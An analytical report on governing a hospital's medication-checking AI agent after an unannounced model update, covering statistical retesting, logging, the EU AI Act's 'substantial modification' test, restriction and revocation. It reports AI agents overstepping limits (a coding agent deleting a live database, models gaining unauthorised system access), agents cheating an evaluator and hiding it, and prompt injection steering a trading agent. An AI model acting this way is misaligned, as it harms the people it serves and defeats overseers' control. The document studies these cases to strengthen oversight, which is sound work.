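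Four days later, a doctor who does not know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley do not want providers to announce every update, since busy clinicians would stop reading the notices. They propose a rule instead:

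disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(t) the same set after the update, Δ a measure of the distance between them, and ε a threshold chosen in advance. The rule rightly compares each update with the original deployment, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. Clinicians would see a short notice in the software they already use, while auditors would get a fuller record.

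Δ and ε are difficult to choose. A distance based on overall accuracy would overlook the elderly patients in the example, so the measurements have to include the groups that matter. For the medication agent, that might mean measuring a separate miss rate for patients over 75. The hospital would then need another 391 dangerous combinations from that group.

### Evidence for a restriction and for a penalty

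Suppose a group of hospitals monitors 1,000 agents, of which 50 have deteriorated. A test with an 80% chance of detecting deterioration and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 40 of the 50, but it would also flag about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

Inconclusive evidence can still be good enough to restrict an agent for a short time. Having pharmacists check every prescription without the agent's help for a week costs money and causes some delay, but a missed drug interaction can kill a patient. An alarm from the sequential test should therefore be enough for a temporary restriction, even before anyone knows the cause. A shift in tool use or first-word probabilities is weaker evidence, because it may have nothing to do with errors. It justifies an immediate retest, and perhaps extra checks until the results arrive.

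A penalty against the supplier requires proof of a breach. A miss rate above the 2% baseline shows that the agent has changed, but the certificate allows up to 3%. If the true rate is 4%, the hospital needs about 1,985 cases to show that it exceeds the limit (using the sample-size formula with p₀ = 0.03), five times as many as it needs to detect the change. The quarterly test of 2,000 cases is just large enough. For a 1% risk of wrongly finding a breach and a 90% chance of detecting a real one, the hospital would need about 4,200.

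Investigators also have to choose the measure in advance. Someone who compares 20 independent aspects of an agent's behaviour at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if nothing has changed.

Statistics alone cannot establish that the supplier was at fault. Whoever imposes the penalty would also need evidence of what changed and when, who made the change, what that party knew, and whether it had a duty to test or give notice. Running the old and new versions on the same cases would help distinguish the effect of the supplier's update from that of a change in the hospital's patients. The supplier should be able to examine the cases and repeat the test. It could dispute that the model tested was the one in use. As Abraham and Bucknall found, public information will not settle that dispute, so the hospital needs records made at the time.

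### What the logs must hold, and who should write them

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act if nobody can trace its behavioural drift. The Act classes systems as high-risk when their intended use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. It requires logging for these systems, and European standards bodies are drafting logging standards.

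For each prescription, the medication agent's log should record the time, the input, the model version and prompt in use, every tool call and its result, the agent's output, and what the pharmacist did next. A separate log should record each change to the system, who made it, who approved it, and any notice from the supplier. The hospital should also record what the agent was allowed to do without approval. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document these permissions consistently, which makes it hard to establish afterwards what a person could have stopped.

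People's decisions need a record too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. All but the last should be on file before anyone acts. If the chief pharmacist saw an alarm in May and kept the agent running, the file would show the reasons at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record makes people answerable, but it holds them accountable only if it can lead to a correction or a sanction.

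The agent must not write the log of its own actions. Its account of what it did comes from the system under investigation, so it may be wrong, and an attacker who has manipulated the agent may have dictated it. An agent that can edit its log can also erase evidence. In July 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database and then reported that it had done so without permission. Investigators cannot rely on agents to report such actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe agents that, between May and July 2026, cheated an evaluator in OpenAI's internal tests and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

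After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic could check its own past evaluations only because it had kept the transcripts. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The hospital's records system should therefore log each request for a patient's record, and a gateway between the agent and its tools should log each tool call. The agent should not have permission to alter either log. The agent's own explanations are also worth keeping, if they are labelled as the agent's.

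Neither the supplier nor the hospital should be the only keeper of the logs, since either may face a penalty because of them. Each could keep its own logs and send the other a hash of them every day, so that neither could later change an entry without the other noticing.

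## Deciding whether the change ends the certification

If the hospital shows that the supplier's update raised the medication agent's miss rate from 2% to 4%, it still has to decide whether the January certification covers the agent it has in June. The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal test for this. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" and defines the term.

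### The test in the AI Act

The test applies to high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment, the Act's form of certification, before the provider can sell them. The provider is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its name. The assessment covers requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

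Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes the definition in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if:

- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service;
- the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it; and
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

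The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use as well as the task. If the hospital began using the medication agent for children, the purpose would change even though the agent would still flag drug combinations.

The condition about compliance is vaguer, because the definition does not specify how large the effect must be or require it to be harmful. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea to older EU product law, and the Machinery Regulation also uses it. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules treats an unforeseen change as substantial if it creates a different hazard or increases the risk. On that reading, an update that made the agent miss fewer combinations would not count as substantial.

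Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader. It treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. An untested model update may affect accuracy, so it would qualify under the recital, but under the article somebody would have to show that it had affected accuracy. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it. The recital's wording is still a good rule for deciding when to test, since nobody knows the effect of a new model beforehand.

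Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. (The FDA's predetermined change control plans do a similar job in the United States.)

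The exception protects patients only if the description is specific. A provider that wrote "we may update the model from time to time" would have foreseen every update without limiting any. Schnurr reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment.

For a new assessment, the *Blue Guide* does not require providers to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. After a model update, the medication agent's supplier would have to measure the miss rate again, but it could reuse its evidence that the agent has no permission to alter prescriptions.

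The provider must obtain the assessment, and a deployer can become a provider under Article 25. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) says a deployer can do so by putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the model.

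These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 43(4) unchanged. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines give the same date, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the medication agent, since Nannini and colleagues classify a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses as a medical device. Until then, the hospital can use the Act's test as a model for its own decisions.

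### Four changes put through the test

A supplier's model update clearly changes the system, so whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw and what the update did. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a recruitment system switches to a newer foundation model, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. This could be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated it. In another, a vendor recalibrates a tool that estimates surgical risks, following a plan declared in advance, and this is probably not a substantial modification.

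A new tool can be easier to judge. If the hospital gave the medication agent a tool that could alter prescriptions, the agent would go from advising pharmacists to changing treatment, and an error could reach a patient without a pharmacist reviewing it. This would be a substantial modification, and the hospital would become the provider. A second interaction database that the agent can only read would be harder to judge. The agent's purpose would stay the same, so the hospital would have to test whether the miss rate had changed. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's choice among tools its provider has already documented and tested is not a modification.

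Changes caused by accumulated memory are harder to classify because nobody decides to make them. Suppose the medication agent keeps notes on the warnings that pharmacists dismiss. After some months it stops raising a warning they have often dismissed, even for patients who need it. If the provider had described the memory, tested its effects and set limits on it, the original assessment would cover a change within those limits. Otherwise the increase in missed warnings would affect compliance, but it would be hard to say when the modification happened.

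If only the patients change, the definition does not apply, because the system is the same. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for elderly patients who take many medicines, and the miss rate doubles. The provider would still have to deal with the decline, because the accuracy requirement still applies and the Act requires providers to monitor compliance throughout a system's life. (The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring.) But the provider would not need a new conformity assessment unless it changed the agent in response.

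This gives providers an odd incentive not to update their systems. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains in a series of overnight updates after an outbreak brings in many older patients. The retraining could trigger a new assessment, whereas leaving the system alone would not.

Changes can also come from other software. In Schnurr's surgical example, a separate system warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating, and it sets its alarm threshold using the risk score from the recalibrated tool. Once the scores shift, the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. A hospital that connects systems this way therefore needs to test them together.

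### Why unplanned drift is the hardest case

Nannini and colleagues separate unplanned drift from adaptation that the provider planned and from learning that updates the model itself. Such learning may be a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it, though the system's designers intended it to learn. In drift, the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memory that shifts its behaviour, or develops ways around human oversight.

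They consider this the hardest case because product law treats a modification as an event. The *Blue Guide* assumes that somebody changes a product and then makes it available again. A drifting agent changes gradually while the same copy keeps running, and it may leave the range of behaviour covered by the initial risk assessment without anyone noticing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the same assumption in the AI Act as a whole, which presumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards.

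A provider also cannot separate ordinary variation from drift without a record of the agent's changing state. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's tool list, memory and operating rules at set intervals, monitoring its behaviour against the baseline, and having a written procedure for deciding when a change meets the definition in Article 3(23). With saved memory, the hospital could run the agent on the same cases with January's notes and with June's, just as it would compare two versions of the model.

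Their conclusion that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent with untraceable drift was meant as a statement of the law in April 2026. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties, so the conclusion is better read as a forecast for 2027 and 2028. The forecast is persuasive, but some providers could avoid much of the difficulty by clearing the agent's memory after each task. The medication agent would lose the useful things it had learned about the hospital, which seems an acceptable loss.

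### The modified system as a new system

Ferrario adapts a theory of identity to explain why the Act treats a modified system as a new one. According to the theory, whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner replaces every plank depends less on its parts than on what it is for and what people expect of it. On this view, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps the same function, has to meet the same requirements in its setting, and meets them to the same degree.

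Taken literally, this would mean that almost every measurement reveals a new system, since the medication agent's miss rate might be 2.0% one month and 2.1% the next. Ferrario allows for changes that the provider determined in advance, and for a performance measure that tolerates small declines. The hospital's 3% limit sets that tolerance. The June agent has the same function and requirements as the January one, but its performance has fallen below the tolerated level, so it counts as a new system and the January certificate applies only to the old one.

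Comparing the test result with the limit would have given the same answer. The theory is more useful when accuracy holds steady. In the triage example, the provider also adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. Clinicians later find that the explanations no longer help them talk to patients' families. The provider insists the system is the same because its accuracy hasn't fallen. Under Ferrario's test, the changed requirements make it a different system unless the provider had determined those changes in advance.

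The theory also raises the question of when two copies in use at the same time count as one system, and the Act gives no criterion for this. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve institutions, and the hospital's engineers have made their own modifications. If that hospital finds a fault, regulators have to decide whether the other licence holders must act too. Test results from one hospital's agent are good evidence about another's only if the two agents match in the respects that matter, which is another reason to record the model, prompt and tools.

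Calling the June agent new determines which assessment it needs, but the supplier should remain accountable for what the agent did between the update and the test.

### Staying below the threshold

Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay just under it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, predict that some deployers will adjust a model through prompts instead of retraining it. They could then argue that the change was too small to make them providers, even if it had the same effect as retraining. Their motive would be to avoid the cost of being a provider, which could reach €400,000 for some systems, according to estimates cited in the paper.

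This is a prediction, because Yew and colleagues had few documented cases of avoidance of the Act to draw on. But the effect of Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude Code suggests that the technique would work.

Providers have other ways to limit their duties. Yew and colleagues note that they can define a system's purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses the system beyond that purpose becomes the provider. Providers can also draw the initial assessment so broadly that every later change counts as foreseen.

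The natural answer is to judge a change by its effects. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr proposes criteria for them that would cover new functions that bring new risks, and changes in behaviour that significantly affect performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr lists revised prompts, retraining and new tools among the changes that may matter. The Commission's draft guidance on a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already distinguishes software updates by whether they add or increase risks. Under a rule based on effects, a firm would gain nothing by revising a prompt instead of retraining the model.

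A threshold based on effects would be an improvement, but firms could still get around it by splitting a change into small steps. Suppose four updates each raise the medication agent's miss rate by 0.4 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 3.6%. By the same sample-size formula as before, detecting the first increase would take about 8,100 cases, so it would probably go unnoticed. Detecting the total increase would take about 590. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each version with the one it certified, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose for disclosing updates.

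Firms could also choose favourable tests. Yew and colleagues expect some developers of general-purpose models to go "benchmark shopping", selecting evaluations that make a model look less capable and so keep it out of a stricter category. A supplier trying to avoid a new assessment could similarly select cases on which the old and new versions perform alike. The certificate should specify in advance how cases will be chosen, as the hospital's does.

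Finally, the effect of a change cannot be measured until it occurs. If the supplier could install an update before testing it, patients would bear the risk until the test. Every new model or prompt should therefore be tested before the agent uses it on live prescriptions, however minor the edit looks. The decision on whether the certification continues can then be based on the result.

### An agent that may revise only part of itself

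Providers that want agents to improve themselves would have to describe the improvements in advance to rely on the exception in Article 43(4). *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tests one way of doing this in a simulated credit business, where an agent screens alerts about customers and flags or clears each one. The agent may revise its instructions, the logic of its tool calls and the way it combines standard checks, but not the underlying model. Every proposed revision has to pass a gate before it takes effect, and the gate logs each decision in a way that would expose later tampering.

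The gate tries the revision on old cases with known answers and admits it only if

(b − c)/n − 1.96 √V > 0 and r ≤ 0.005

Here n is the number of cases in which the error that prompted the revision could occur. Of these, b is the number that the current version gets wrong and the revision gets right, and c is the reverse. The improvement is (b − c)/n, and V is its estimated variance. The last term, r, is the share of the current version's correct answers that the revision would get wrong. The improvement has to be larger than chance would readily explain, and r can be at most 0.5%.

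In each run the agent received 23,000 alerts, and the rule for flagging changed after 70% of them. In one version, the share of a company that an owner had to hold before the agent should flag the case rose from 25% to 40%. Akhtyamov tested three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity and ran each combination ten times, making 90 runs. Ten experimental arms received the same alerts, including an agent that never adapted, one that received the correct revision immediately, and one that received it 2,000 alerts late, to represent a human engineer. Another adapted without the gate, adopting any revision that reduced the errors visible in recent alerts.

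With the gate, the agent adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed revisions, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of old cases. Without it, the agent adopted 550, of which 309 increased errors. The ungated agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged in 49 of the 90 runs. At the middle level of severity, when the new rule removed some kinds of alert from its scope, the ungated agent missed 79.7% of these cases on average, compared with 1.8% for the gated agent. Both agents raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless cases, so the difference would not have been visible from false alarms alone.

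The difference arose because the simulated analysts reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. They saw all the false alarms but few of the misses, so the ungated agent reduced its visible errors by flagging fewer alerts. A medication agent that revised itself in response to dismissed warnings could fail the same way.

The gate also blocked some good revisions. When the old cases were still labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct revision 470 times. Somebody therefore has to write down the new rule and relabel the old cases before the agent can adapt. For the most severe version of one rule change, the gate rejected the correct revision in five of ten runs with a 0.5% tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, it accepted the correct revision in all ten runs and accepted no harmful revisions.

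These figures are weak evidence of how a real agent would perform. Neither the agent nor the program that proposed revisions was a language model. The agent followed fixed rules with a 2% random error, and the possible revisions always included a correct one. The separate cases used to check the gate came from the same stream as the gate's own cases, so Akhtyamov expected to find no harmful revisions there. The comparison with the ungated agent is more informative, although it depends on the assumption that staff rarely check cleared alerts.

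The design suits Article 43(4), because a provider could put the permitted revisions and the gate's rule in its technical documentation before selling the system. However, the gate checks only revisions the agent proposes. Akhtyamov acknowledges that it does not protect against a supplier updating the hosted model the agent runs on, as happened to the hospital.

### The medication agent in June

The hospital's own certification has ended because the whole 95% interval for June's miss rate is above the 3% limit. The hospital does not have to establish who changed the agent or how large the change was in technical terms. If the supplier had announced the update and a retest had found 42 misses in 2,000 cases, the certification could have continued with the new version.

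If the AI Act's duties already applied, the supplier would also need a new conformity assessment because it changed the system while the hospital was using it. The supplier might argue that everyone foresaw the change, since the January certificate lists a new model version among the events that require a retest. But the certificate is the hospital's document, and the Act's test depends on what the provider foresaw in its own assessment. Expecting updates in general is also different from determining a particular change and its performance in advance. Even a plan that allowed any update with a miss rate of up to 3% would not cover this update.

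The agent's purpose has not changed, so the decision depends on accuracy. The update is better seen as a substantial modification, because the assessment approved a system with a particular level of performance and patients now face twice as many missed combinations. That is an increase in risk of the kind the *Blue Guide* describes. The Act sets no maximum miss rate for medication software, so the supplier could argue that catching 96% of dangerous combinations is still accurate enough. That argument would be much stronger if the miss rate had risen only to 2.4%, and the AI Office's guidelines may eventually clarify how large an increase counts as substantial. The hospital does not become the provider, because it changed nothing.

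The cause matters more under the Act than under the hospital's certificate. If new medicines had produced the same rise while the agent stayed the same, the hospital's certification would still have ended. Under the Act, however, this would not have been a substantial modification, so the supplier would not have needed a new assessment on that ground.

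## Restricting, suspending and restoring the agent

The medication agent's January certification has ended, but the agent can still open patient records with its key. The hospital has to restrict what the agent may do, and should do so before anyone knows whether the supplier, the hospital or nobody was at fault. Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a day and one in 20 contains a dangerous combination. When the agent's miss rate rises from 2% to 4%, it misses two combinations a day instead of one. If the hospital waited 60 days for the supplier's records before acting, the agent would miss 60 more combinations than at its January rate, and pharmacists would probably not catch them all.

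The hospital can restrict an agent early because a restriction does not depend on blame, and it can lift a mistaken restriction within days. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of permissions for agents that change, in which an agent's authority may shrink at any time but grow only on specified evidence.

The alternative is to leave the agent's authority in place until someone proves a fault. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns of systems that fail silently and keep running after the reason for authorising them has changed or disappeared. One cause it lists is checking authority when someone grants it but not when the agent uses it.

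### From closer review to revocation

Switching the agent off is one of several options. A hospital's policy could set out a series of steps, ending with suspension, which temporarily removes the agent's authority, and revocation, which ends it.

| Step | What the agent may still do | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Everything it did before, while people check more of its work | A shift in tool use or first-word probabilities; an unannounced model change |
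| Lower limits | The same kinds of action, for smaller sums, fewer patients or with fewer tools | Errors concentrated in one part of the work; conditions that the certification tests did not cover |
| Human approval | Prepare an action, and carry it out once a person agrees | An alarm from a test of the error rate, if a reviewer could recognise a bad action |
| Recommendation only | Give advice, which a person may act on | A failed retest, if the advice is still useful |
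| Suspension | Nothing for now | Signs of harm that a reviewer could not catch in time, such as a hijacked agent or missing logs |
| Revocation | Nothing | A confirmed fault that the supplier cannot or will not correct |

The hospital does not have to take the steps in order. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, the hospital should suspend it immediately. The right step also depends on what the agent could do next. An unexplained shift in tool use might justify requiring human approval for an agent that makes payments, but only closer review for one that drafts summaries.

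The medication agent can only flag prescriptions, so requiring human approval or limiting it to recommendations would change nothing. The hospital can instead change how much pharmacists rely on it. After an alarm, pharmacists could decide on each prescription before seeing the agent's result. At five minutes each, 1,000 prescriptions a day would take 83 hours of pharmacists' time, so the hospital might have to start with the wards where a drug interaction would be most dangerous.

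A stolen key needs separate treatment. The hospital should revoke it immediately, even if the agent is working perfectly, and issue a new one.

### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

A person can decide how to respond to each alarm, but an agent that places orders every few seconds may need software to adjust its limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a method for this, called ACCA, and tests it on a trading agent.

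The method first requires the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, to declare a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. In the main test, the ceiling is $30,000 per order. The software refuses any consequential action that the principal has not listed, including kinds of trade that nobody had thought of.

The software then checks the evidence that the agent works properly. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and in date, and applicable if present conditions match those under which it was obtained. A trading test from a calm market is still valid during a crash, but it is no longer applicable. Similarly, January's 2% miss rate is still accurate for the January model, but it is weak evidence about the model running in June.

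Evidence that is both valid and applicable can support claims, such as the claim that the agent trades safely without supervision. The principal's policy specifies how much authority each set of claims justifies. The result is the agent's effective authority, meaning what it may do at this moment, which can be less than its credential allows:

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), where A_eff ≤ A

Here A is the ceiling, X the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E* the valid and applicable evidence, C the supported claims and P the policy. The inequality means effective authority can never be more permissive than the ceiling in any respect.

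F stands for whatever rules the principal has chosen, so ACCA cannot determine how a hospital should respond to a 4% miss rate. In one test, two policies received identical evidence after the same market change. The cautious policy cut the order limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

Every change in effective authority also raises a version number, which the paper calls an epoch. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the version becomes 42. A worker that relied on the earlier approval would exceed the new limit. Under ACCA, a gateway in front of the broker compares the two version numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The agent would have to request approval again under version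 42, even for an order within the new limit.

Another example is closer to the hospital's problem because only the agent's behaviour changes. A trading agent reads outside material that contains instructions, and a monitor finds that these instructions increasingly influence its actions. Permission to trade live depends on the claim that the agent follows the right instructions, so the policy withdraws that permission. The software does not need to establish whether the agent is confused or under attack. The agent may still analyse securities, make recommendations and propose orders of up to $1,000, but a person must approve the orders and a separate process must carry them out.

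That example is an illustration, and none of the reported tests involved a change in behaviour. In the main test, the market moved into conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost permission to trade live, and the version number rose from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's authority under version 3. In another test, the version changed from 1 to 2 after an action had been approved. The gateway rejected the action, and the simulated broker received no call. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority or version number.

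These results show that the software follows its rules in one simulated trading domain. The paper's sole author also wrote the software and the tests, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. The tests gave the software each change as an input, whereas a hospital has to discover the change itself. In a separate benchmark, recalculating authority took about 3.6 millionths of a second. But detecting that the medication agent's miss rate has doubled takes about 400 dangerous combinations with known answers, and the version number would stay the same until the doubling was detected.

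There is some evidence that approvals go wrong in this way in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 advisories about flaws in three deployed agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the agent did something the approval did not cover. A version number could help with the first five, but for the other 12 the gateway would also have to compare the details of the action with what somebody had approved.

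### Changes that suspend the permission itself

ACCA recalculates how much an agent may do. Zhang and Zhang add a separate test of whether the agent should keep its permission at all. When granting permission, the user lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the permission before the next protected action, however small that action is. A hospital that approved one supplier's model might therefore suspend the agent after a switch to another supplier, even if the agent's next task were only to read one record.

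The suggested response depends on what changed. After a change of model or standing instructions, someone should measure the agent again. A new tool calls for new limits, and a new sub-agent should receive less authority than the agent that created it. If the change weakens the logging, the approval rules or another safeguard, the system should block the agent until someone outside the agent's control has approved the update. The agent's task can also move into a riskier phase while the agent stays the same, for example when a programming agent goes from testing code to publishing it.

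Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling by changing itself, using a chain of four sets:

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B

An action's actual effects (Eff) must lie within the requested effects (Req), which must lie within the currently active permissions (P), which must lie within the ceiling (B). The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a monitor the agent cannot alter, and that the request fully describes the action's effects. If a tool's owner rewrites it so that "read a record" also sends a copy elsewhere, the actual effects go beyond those requested.

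The model has not been tried on working agents, so nobody knows how often it would suspend one over a harmless change. A hospital that listed too few permitted changes would get many needless suspensions.

### Queued actions and delegated sub-agents

Suppose the hospital also has an agent that buys medicines, and the hospital revokes the agent's key. A purchase could still go through, because the agent may already have placed an order in a queue, reserved stock with a wholesaler, or given part of the job to a sub-agent that has its own key.

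Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent appears to have stopped. A service confirms the cancellation, the agent's token no longer works, and its program has ended. But a remote worker has already accepted a message from the queue, and it completes the reservation. The confirmation shows only that the service accepted a request to cancel. Revoking the token does not affect tokens derived from it or work already accepted, and the end of one program does not show whether others are still running elsewhere. Credentials that expire unless somebody renews them limit how long a lost agent can go on acting, but work accepted before they expire can still be completed afterward.

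The proposed remedy begins by retiring the old authorisation, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could carry out an action then blocks requests that rely on it. Finally, the system accounts for each outstanding task, key, reservation and message, and reports that the authority has ended, that some of it is still active, or that its status is unknown. If a service does not reply, the status stays unknown.

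In Zhu and Wang's tests, cancelling the task did not stop an already scheduled action in either of two runs. Retiring the authorisation without a barrier also failed to stop it. The action was rejected in two runs with a barrier, in one after a restart, and in one where an out-of-date process tried to act. These runs were among 17 prepared cases, all of which ended as expected. No outside service took part, so the tests support the design but do not show that a real wholesaler's system could do the same. The hospital would have to ask its wholesalers for such a barrier, and if a wholesaler offered no way to check, the hospital would not know whether an action had been stopped.

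Cancelling everything connected to the agent would be simpler but could stop legitimate work. The remote worker might also be handling an order for another department under a separate authorisation. Zhu and Wang let that work continue if the system can link it to that authorisation alone.

A barrier cannot undo what an agent did before the barrier was in place. For the medication agent, a late flag would do little harm. The greater danger comes from prescriptions it passed as safe after the supplier's update, so pharmacists need to recheck them, starting with those for patients who are still taking the medicines.

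### When stopping does harm

An agent that performs worse than it did in January may still be better than no agent. Suppose pharmacists working alone miss 10% of dangerous combinations. With the agent running, they check less carefully the prescriptions it has passed, and they catch only half of the combinations it missed. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison:

| Arrangement | Dangerous combinations that reach patients |
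|---|---|
| Agent in January, missing 2% | 1% |
| Agent in June, missing 4% | 2% |
| Agent switched off | 10% |
| Pharmacists decide first, then see the June agent's flags | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, switching the agent off would let through five times as many dangerous combinations as leaving it on. Switching it off would be safer only if the agent missed more than 20% of them. Having pharmacists decide first is the best arrangement, although the 0.4% figure is optimistic because it depends on people and software finding different cases difficult. The hospital should therefore keep the agent's warnings but stop treating the absence of a warning as a sign that a combination is safe.

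The comparison would be different if the agent might be copying patient records to an outsider. A pharmacist's check would not prevent that, so the hospital should suspend the agent and accept the extra misses while it arranges more staff.

Suspension can also mislead people. The medication agent flags prescriptions on a list, so a prescription without a flag looks the same whether the agent has passed it or never checked it. If the hospital suspends the agent, the list must mark every prescription as unchecked. In other fields, the danger is stopping halfway. A trading agent may leave a position open, and a machine needs a safe state in which to stop.

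An attacker could also exploit the restrictions by planting apparently bad evidence so that the software keeps cutting an agent's authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* calls this an "authority-denial" attack. It suggests seeking a second source when the evidence is ambiguous, but acting at once on a confirmed failure such as tampered software. The paper's tests did not cover such attacks.

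### Notice, reasons and appeal

A party that can suspend an agent may do so for its own benefit. *Delegation Rights* models a platform that can refuse any automated agent. The platform may refuse an agent to protect its systems, but it can also threaten refusal to demand better terms once a user and a supplier have spent money making the agent work there. Users and suppliers who expect this invest too little. A hospital could face the same problem if the company that runs its records system suspends the hospital's medication-checking agent on safety grounds while selling a rival product.

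In an emergency, the hospital has to restrict the agent before the hearing, but it should still tell the supplier and the agent's users on the same day. The notice should name the person who decided and give the date of the next review. It should also give a reason the supplier can check, such as "80 misses in 2,000 cases, against a limit of 3%", rather than just "safety concerns". If the details would help an attacker, the hospital can withhold them until it has fixed the vulnerability, but it should record why.

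The supplier then needs a chance to correct the fault or dispute the finding. It might restore the January model, show that the test cases were unusually hard, or argue that the restriction is wider than the evidence justifies. It should receive the cases the hospital used, since the retest will use new ones.

After 14 days, someone senior to the person who imposed a suspension should have to end it or renew it with written reasons. The agent should stay restricted until they decide. If the suspension simply expired, an agent with a 4% miss rate could return to full use because a committee had not met. If nobody decides, the supplier should be able to go straight to appeal, so that the hospital cannot keep a sound agent out of use by doing nothing.

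An appeal against the chief pharmacist's decision to restrict the agent should go to a reviewer who took no part in that decision. The reviewer should be able to uphold, narrow or cancel the restriction. An appeal should not lift the restriction automatically, because patients would bear the risk while the reviewer considered the appeal.

Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to intervene while an agent is still working. At the hospital, any pharmacist could be allowed to pause the agent. Restarting it should require more authority, because a mistaken restart would expose patients to the fault again.

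### Returning the agent to service

How much the hospital has to retest depends on how the supplier fixed the problem. If the supplier restores the January model, the January evidence applies again, much as the trading agent's evidence did when the market returned to normal. The hospital should still confirm that the model, prompt and tools match the certificate, and run a short test in case something else has changed. A newly corrected model has no such evidence, so it needs the full test on new cases.

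For a return to service, as for any renewal, the whole 95% interval for the agent's miss rate should be below the 3% limit. In a test of 2,000 cases, this allows about 45 misses. An agent with a true miss rate of 2% would fail this test about 19% of the time, although its rate is below the limit. With 4,000 cases it would fail only about 2% of the time, so the supplier might reasonably offer to pay for the larger test.

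The supplier should not be able to keep retesting the agent until it passes. An agent with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test of 2,000 cases, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The hospital could allow one repeat and then require the supplier to explain what it has changed.

The agent's own records are not enough to restore its authority. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and task histories often come from the same session that would benefit from them. They would require something the agent cannot produce itself, such as an independent evaluation or a new signature from a person. Pharmacists who did not choose or install the agent should therefore run the retest. The chief pharmacist, as the agent's owner, would sign the new certificate. If the inquiry is also examining whether the chief pharmacist ignored an alarm,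 a second person should sign too.

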